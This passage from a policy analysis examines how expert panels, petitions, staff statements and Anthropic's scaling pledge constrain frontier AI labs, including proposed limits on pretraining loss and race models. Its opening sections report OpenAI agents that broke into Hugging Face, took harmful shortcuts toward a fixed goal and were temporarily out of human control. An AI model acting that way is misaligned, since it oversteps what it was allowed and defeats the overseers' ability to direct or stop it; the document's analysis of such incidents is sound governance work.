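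Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that permit it. He said all three conditions had now occurred in a real system. The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of the agents for a while, though people eventually stopped them. The Panel gave no probability for anything worse, but noted that stopping these agents did not prove people could stop more capable ones.

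The Panel made no recommendations here either, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and having outsiders examine them. The assessment came out about two months after the incident ended, which is very fast for an international scientific body, and the Panel released it unedited while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. It could work this quickly because both companies had disclosed what happened and METR had investigated. The Panel analyses existing research and cannot demand a company's records, so it would have had much less to assess if OpenAI had kept quiet.

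### Who the reports hold responsible

Some critics think the Panel directs attention away from the people who build AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces this to the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is designed to operate with some degree of autonomy. In 2023 it dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design. The Panel describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of who designs them or sets their objectives. Officials often copy definitions from one document to the next, so Salvaggio expects this one to affect policy for years.

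The criticism of the definition is fair, but it is less fair to the report as a whole. Salvaggio acknowledges one passage in which the Panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but there are others. For instance, the members write that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable", and that decisions about safeguards and release are mostly made inside private firms.

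The report is, however, lenient toward individual companies. It uses a mother's testimony to Congress to recount the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, but it doesn't name the company that made the chatbot. This omission spares the company the reputational pressure that *Gender Shades* put on the companies it named.

The brief on Hugging Face names OpenAI, but Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to how it describes the agents. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving the agents a fixed goal, closing off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing its rules weakly, and that nothing malfunctioned. The Panel compares some of the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people, and writes that some agents "willingly" risked their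 reward to benefit the group. In the view of Tucker and colleagues, such text is only a plausible continuation of what the model has learned and been shown, and is not evidence of intentions. They want governments to hold the company liable, as they would the maker of any other unsafe product.

The Panel had anticipated part of this. It explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. It also discussed liability, but noted difficulties such as proving what caused the damage and deciding what counts as reasonable care with a new technology. Tucker and colleagues are right that a court can hold a company responsible without deciding whether an agent has intentions.

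They are less convincing when they treat the technical question as a distraction. If the agents' conduct came only from a badly built test, OpenAI can rebuild the test, but if it came partly from how OpenAI trains its models, the company would have to change its training, and its competitors might have to as well. That would cost far more, so a company has a strong reason to prefer the first explanation. On this point the Panel's reading is more demanding for the industry, though it is vaguer about who should pay.

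### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies organise their reports around what they call the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology changes faster than researchers can study it, so by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues stress that a government that acts too early may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

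Asking for more evidence can also be a way to avoid a decision. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". An AI company that keeps its test results to itself can truthfully say that there is no public proof of harm. Some AI executives talk openly about the dangers, but Hiscott suggests that they may do this to persuade regulators that only the companies understand those dangers.

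The opposite worry is that people will use weak evidence to justify bad rules. Planned Obsolescence takes extinction from AI seriously and still sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against basing policy on estimates of its probability. It predicts that if governments stopped insisting on scientific evidence, the result would be bans on vaccines more often than careful rules for AI. Politicians who want to act on a hunch can always find an expert who agrees. This argument carries more weight because it comes from someone who wants governments to act on AI.

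Hiscott suggests starting with rules that produce evidence. Governments could require companies to register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor what happens after release, and could fund research institutes that do not depend on the industry. None of this limits what a company may build, so a mistake would do fairly little harm. If the risks turned out to be small, the same records would show it. The recombinant DNA moratorium went further, but it was short and narrow. A long halt to frontier AI development would need much stronger evidence, because companies and their users would lose far more.

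### What the companies did

No frontier AI company appears to have publicly cited either report as a reason for changing what it trains, releases or publishes. The companies reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, and a comment or finding may have influenced someone inside one of them, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

The decisions that Bengio and colleagues record mostly have other explanations. Companies added safeguards against biological weapons after running their own tests. Many of the plans for managing risk followed promises that governments obtained at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out that month, so it may have helped set the agenda, but the companies made their promises to governments, not to scientists.

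This is roughly what one would expect, since neither body asked the companies for anything or has any power over them. Both write for governments, so if their reports do restrain a company, it will probably be through governments, and that may take years to show. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

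## Two petitions on the pace of AI: the 2023 pause letter and the 2026 staff statement

In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to slow down, which neither of the international panels did. The letter had little visible effect on what the companies trained. In July 2026 over a thousand of the companies' employees signed a statement on the same subject, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The employees had much more influence than the 2023 signatories but asked for much less.

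### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published the letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The institute suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it.

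Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed the 2023 pause letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The academics who signed could embarrass the companies and appeal to governments, but they did not threaten to withhold anything, for example by refusing to collaborate with OpenAI or send it students. By contrast, the scientists who boycotted KAIST in 2018 had refused to work with the university.

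Some researchers thought the letter exaggerated the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng of Stanford argued against the pause at a public event in April. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. Ng pointed out that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and thought it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand.

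Timnit Gebru and her co-authors objected for nearly the opposite reason. The letter cited their paper on stochastic parrots as evidence of risk, but they complained that it focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They still wanted to restrain the companies, through laws that would make them disclose their training data and answer for the harm their products caused.

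Others disagreed about the remedy. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Because experts disagreed about whether to pause, why, and for how long, a company that wanted to continue could easily cite a respected critic.

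### What the labs did in those six months

The main events between late March and late September 2023 were these:

- **April:** Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.
- **May:** Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model.
- **July:** Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI.
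- **July:** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release. They did not promise to pause.
- **September:** Anthropic published conditions under which it would pause by itself.

OpenAI may have met the letter's central demand for a while, but this does not count as a constraint, because Altman gave no sign that the company had changed its plans. Google seems to have done what the signatories asked it not to do. When it introduced Gemini that December, it reported that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it used.

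A year after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that instead of pausing, companies had invested vast sums in training ever larger systems. The letter may have had more effect on governments. Ian Hogarth, one of the signatories, became chair of the British government's AI taskforce in June 2023, and Britain held the Bletchley Park summit that November. But ChatGPT had become famous some months before the letter, so ministers might have acted without the letter.

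Two shorter statements followed. In May 2023, hundreds of experts, including more than 100 professors of AI, signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This time Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed too. The statement did not commit them to any action, and some critics suspected it was a publicity exercise.

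In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading companies did not. The proposal would have given scientific consensus real power over the companies, but AI researchers have no accepted way to decide when they have reached a consensus.

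### What the employees asked for

The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count soon rose to 1,171, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

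The three-paragraph staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that their systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. It says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing the whole field on purpose. Its one request is that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

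The employees did not ask any company to slow down. They set no date and did not say how capable AI would have to become before a slowdown was necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Headlines such as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) will have given many readers a different impression.

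They did not list the tools either. Nolan reports that some experts want something like nuclear arms control, with the same rules for every company and a way to verify that each follows them. At a minimum, that would require inspectors whom the companies cannot easily deceive and a measure of progress that works across companies.

The personal comments beneath the statement show how much the signatories differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government. The statement's vague wording probably made it easier for people with such different hopes to sign it.

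### Support, opposition and suspicion

Anthropic noted in its endorsement that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. In a more detailed endorsement, OpenAI said it expected that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would have to control the pace. It hoped to work on the necessary tools with other labs and open-source developers, under American leadership. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), which quotes both endorsements, found no endorsement from Google's official account. Two weeks earlier, however, Hassabis had proposed an international body that could slow the industry if necessary.

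Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected on the day the statement came out, arguing that preaching doom and centralising control over AI was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it. By September, Altman and Musk supported Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg objected again, writing that each lab could already move as slowly as safety required (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta had held back an AI agent called Muse for several months to make it safer, he wrote, and "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

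This is a reasonable challenge to companies that say they would slow down if their competitors did. A lab that stopped training for a year would probably lose customers and staff to labs that carried on. Delaying one product by a few months does a company much less harm and does not require a treaty. But Zuckerberg's approach leaves each company to judge its own safety and does nothing about a competitor that judges badly.

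Some academics and people in the industry suspected that front-runners who were losing their lead wanted to change the rules, 虎嗅网 reports. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company gets rules written to suit itself. A common limit on capability would be an odd way to protect a lead, because the leader would reach it first while everyone else caught up. Leaders could still benefit if the rules froze the existing ranking, or if smaller companies and developers of open models could not afford to comply. Whether they would benefit depends mostly on the details of the rules, and the statement is too vague to settle this.

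### What happened by December 2026

In a September essay, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed in July. He wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had advanced so fast since roughly that summer. The proposal raised legal as well as political problems. Chatbot subscribers soon sued several companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

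The American government's closest response was a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, which Altman described as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. *Pacing the Frontier* had called for an international effort, so the accord was at best a partial answer.

The companies made more progress on measurement. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research was done by AI, how well it oversaw its agents, and how it divided its computing power. Two months later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signer of the July statement, proposed a measure for an actual limit.

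The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. To calculate the pretraining loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen before and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*.

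A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity, e<sup>L</sup>, expresses the loss as a number of choices. With a loss of 0.7, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published this figure for its models since GPT-3.5, although the data would help competitors judge its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. He proposed that developers agree on a limit and not train past it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, possibly a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected major new abilities when the loss reached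 about 0.68 to 0.70.

The data suggest there may be little time to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A model would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

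### The trouble with a limit on pretraining loss

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another signatory of the July statement, published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he welcomed Pachocki's data but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection was that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

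Companies might also respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous even if it slowed progress.

Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it look weaker than it was.

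Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their results, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with −ln *p* values that sum to 70. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses are 0.70 and 0.50. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same test text. OpenAI took its test text from its own code, which competitors presumably cannot see.

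Kaplan would add three measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to automated research and monitoring. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would help, but less than other proposals for slowing down. The disagreement is mostly about which measures to combine, and it may be small, since Pachocki had already proposed using perplexity with "other measurements".

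OpenAI and Anthropic did change what they published. They gave competitors useful information, and the measures they released are an early version of the technical tools that the July signatories wanted. The July statement probably contributed to this change, because Pachocki and Kaplan had signed it, but Pachocki linked the need for shared measures to Amodei's essay. The companies may also have been competing for a good reputation, since Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to match OpenAI's disclosure four days before it did. By early December the companies had still not agreed on a limit, and OpenAI's published loss data showed no slowdown.

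### Why employees may be more persuasive than professors

Belfield wrote before either petition, but the two frameworks in his 2020 paper help explain why they fared so differently. One concerns epistemic communities, the networks of experts who share a policy aim. Belfield took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions that make such experts more persuasive:

| Condition | 2023 pause letter | 2026 staff statement |
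|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met: GPT-4 had just come out | Met: OpenAI had just disclosed the breach of Hugging Face |
| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Partly met: some knew ministers, but few had influence inside the labs | Met: some signatories ran the labs |
| There are respected data, and the aim suits existing institutions | Mostly unmet: few data on extreme risks, and a pause conflicted with the labs' plans | Largely met: labs had data on automated research, and developing tools required no change of plan |
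| They act at an early or technical stage of policymaking | Partly met: the debate was new, but they demanded an immediate halt | Met: they wanted technical work before any decision to slow down |
| They are credible and more united than their opponents | Partly met: eminent signatories, but other experts publicly disagreed | Largely met: signatories from rival labs agreed, though Zuckerberg did not |

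Access was probably the most important reason for the difference. Uncertainty and prominence cannot explain it, because both petitions had them. But the employees were united, and their request fit their companies' plans, largely because they asked for so little. If they had demanded an immediate six-month pause, many would probably not have signed, and OpenAI might not have endorsed the statement. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that employees are better than professors at persuading companies.

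Belfield's other framework treats AI researchers as workers bargaining with an employer. Workers have bargaining power if they can make refusal expensive for the employer and can bear the cost of a dispute themselves. He considered five economic factors:

- **The product.** AI models need continual maintenance and improvement, so a company suffers quickly if its researchers stop work. In 2023 the professors had no work at the labs to stop.
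- **How the company produces it.** In 2020 a lab could not function without highly skilled people. By June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing most of its code, so the automation that the employees warned about may also be making them easier to replace.
- **The labour market.** Belfield expected more people to train in AI but was unsure whether demand would grow faster. For the best researchers it evidently did, and they can find another job far more easily than most workers.
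- **The rules of bargaining.** Few AI researchers belong to a union, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can say. This favours employers in any dispute with staff. The academics of 2023 could speak more freely, but they had no negotiations with the labs at all.
- **Willingness to act together.** More than a thousand employees signed in 2026, but they did not collectively threaten to strike or resign. The 2023 signatories were far more numerous and made no such threat either.

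Most of the employees' bargaining power therefore went unused. At Anthropic and OpenAI, management agreed with the statement, so there was nothing to bargain about. Meta was a better test of that power, because Zhao and Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research, had signed the statement and Zuckerberg opposed it. He had not changed his mind by mid-September. Meta is only one company, though, and its employees might have had more success if they had refused to work on something.

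### Project Maven as a model

Google's employees had more success in 2018, when their protest against analysing drone footage for the Pentagon helped persuade the company not to renew its Project Maven contract. That October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end a rule that forced full-time staff to settle disputes through private arbitration.

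In those disputes, employees wanted something Google could do on its own. Even if a competitor took over Project Maven after Google left, the protesters would still have got what they wanted. But if only one lab slows down, AI as a whole advances almost as fast as before.

Belfield also describes employees as veto players, people whose agreement is necessary for any change. The Pentagon needed Google's management and enough of its engineers to cooperate, so the engineers could obstruct the project by refusing. In a coordinated slowdown, the companies hold the veto instead, because any major lab can spoil the agreement by refusing to join. The Maven protest is therefore a poor guide to what employees can achieve on the pace of AI, though it still shows how they can resist particular uses.

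Such campaigns are also exhausting. Two Google employees who opposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, called the repeated protests "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) noted signs that workers had become less resistant to military contracts. In 2026, though, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). Like the Maven protesters, they wanted their employers to refuse particular uses.

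### OpenAI's change of politics

Employees may have had their clearest influence on OpenAI's political positions. Researchers and other staff told Axios that they had helped move the company from opposing regulation and pro-regulation candidates to working with lawmakers in several states. Curi reports that OpenAI recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

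OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed debate among the staff but said that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". Both explanations could be true, because the researchers see the technology first and can tell executives what worries them. But the staff have an interest in exaggerating their influence, which the company has an interest in playing down so that it seems to follow evidence instead of pressure.

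People close to the companies gave Curi a more commercial explanation. As public hostility to AI grew and safety incidents attracted attention, executives came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to make the rules as favourable as possible. This could explain the general change of direction even without staff pressure. It doesn't explain as well why Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a planned donation to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's own researchers had openly attacked.

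An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI companies' chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Both comments suggest that people who deal with the company take its researchers' power seriously, though the second source has reason to resent that power. Supporting a bill does not change what OpenAI trains or releases, but a law could later do so, and could also bind OpenAI's competitors.

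## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the pressure of competition

Zuckerberg argued in 2026 that a lab worried about safety could slow down without waiting for its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to do so if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, before the most demanding part took effect.

### What Anthropic promised

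Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as helping people make biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger defences against theft and misuse.

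Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the defences were not ready, and to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

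Anthropic also needed to notice the danger in time. It planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be below that level.

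The idea came from outside researchers. Anthropic credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, which later became METR, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The researchers could not force the policy on Anthropic, but the company was willing to take their advice because its leaders already shared many of the researchers' worries.

From the start, Anthropic allowed that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe with AI. It widened this exception in a footnote to the May 2025 version, writing that if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent precautions, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to act. The footnote made the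 promise to pause conditional on what competitors did, a change that readers who skipped the footnotes would have missed.

### What the promise changed

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to misuse in this way without something very like the policy. He helped METR develop the idea behind the policy in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source. But he doubted whether the result had been worth the effort, which makes his account more credible. The policy therefore probably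 constrained what Anthropic released.

Competitors copied it too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had done so.

Meanwhile Anthropic made several of its own requirements easier to meet. In its first-year review, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the deadline had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. It also decided, in the same month that it activated the third-level safeguards, that they need not protect a model from theft by the company's most sophisticated insiders. Each change had a technical justification, and Anthropic added some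 new danger thresholds as well, but the company still wrote the rules, interpreted them and judged its own compliance.

### The February 2026 revision

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the general promise to pause and sets out two sets of precautions. Anthropic will take the first set, which includes keeping its third-level safeguards, whatever its competitors do. The second set is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

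According to the new text, if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models had come out by the time they ended.
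- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so a warning from Anthropic was unlikely to produce regulation.
- One company could not meet the requirements planned for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The first reason is the evidence dilemma, which Anthropic faced even with full access to its own models. It is a good argument against relying on a single threshold but a weaker one for dropping the pause, because Anthropic had dealt with the same uncertainty in 2025 by assuming the worst and adding safeguards.

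Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said that Anthropic's leaders had since come to think its models could well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required defences ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company just as much in some other way. He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, since admitting to them would have stopped the company's work. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But pledges of this kind are flawed because a company that must stop work when it finds danger has a reason not to find any.

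### How outsiders received it

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction to the revision was "rather negative". They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to view the revision more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also valued its new promise to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only by its staff. But they noted that Anthropic would still largely be judging itself. They also argued that if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

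Others felt deceived. One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. The critic argued that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding, but said he had always expected the policy to change a lot. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's household both stood to gain a great deal from the company's success.

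In April 2026 Anthropic reworded two passages of its policy in response to critics' questions. In one of the new sentences, the company states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. By July the policy was at version 3.4.

### When it pays to hold back

Anthropic kept the promise while the safeguards were affordable and withdrew it when it foresaw a cost it was unwilling to bear. A simple model shows why this might happen to any company. Suppose a company cares only about money. Let *G* be what it gains by going ahead with a model now instead of waiting, *p* the chance that criticism leads to a loss, for instance because customers leave or a regulator intervenes, and *L* the size of that loss. The company holds back if

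*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose going ahead is worth $4 billion, and there is a 10% chance that criticism will cost the company $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the company goes ahead. To stop it, critics would have to raise the chance above 40%, raise the possible loss above $40 billion, or raise both by less. Their task is much easier when *G* is small. The companies named in *Gender Shades* gained almost nothing by leaving their software as it was, so a modest threat to their reputations was enough to make them change it.

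The calculation leaves out harm to other people that the company never has to pay for. A catastrophe that bankrupted Anthropic would cost the company no more than its own value, however many people died.

Now add a competitor. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the $4 billion consists of sales that one company takes from the other if it alone goes ahead. If both go ahead, neither takes any sales, but each still runs a 10% risk of losing $10 billion. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

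| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: +3 |
| **A goes ahead** | A: +3, B: −4 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B waits, A does better by going ahead, because it gains $3 billion instead of nothing. If B goes ahead, A should go ahead too, because it loses $1 billion instead of $4 billion. B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and lose $1 billion each, although both would have preferred that both wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Without criticism, neither company would lose anything by racing, so criticism makes the race unprofitable, but it does not end it.

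Karnofsky thinks the real situation "does not fit" this model because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Such a company may think the danger is negligible, or expect to overtake the others in a fast race. It would rather all companies continued than all paused, so it has no reason to sign an agreement, and only a government could stop it. Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown suggests that Meta may be one of these companies.

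### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race predates all of these companies' policies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1 and another team's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

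In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses precaution *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own precaution to just below *s* − *d*. With enmity *e*, that is worth doing if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. This is true whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader cannot choose more precaution than *d*/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.3, the chance would be 40%.

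Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses partly to make a common limit possible, but each company can also use the figures to judge how close its competitors are, which could add to the danger.

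The model leaves out nearly all the ways scientific criticism might constrain developers. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and the teams cannot make an agreement or check that others are keeping it. Each team chooses its precautions only once. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, whereas in practice a more reliable AI system may also sell better.

Even so, the model fits Anthropic's revised policy rather well. In an appendix, the company still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have anything comparable. It also promises that if all its close competitors can demonstrate strong precautions, it will delay until it matches them. In both situations, Anthropic would lose comparatively little by waiting.

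### "Not a safe AI company"

Nine months after the revision, the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, organised a public attack on Anthropic's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Its signatories said that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and uses its safety branding to attract investors and staff. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

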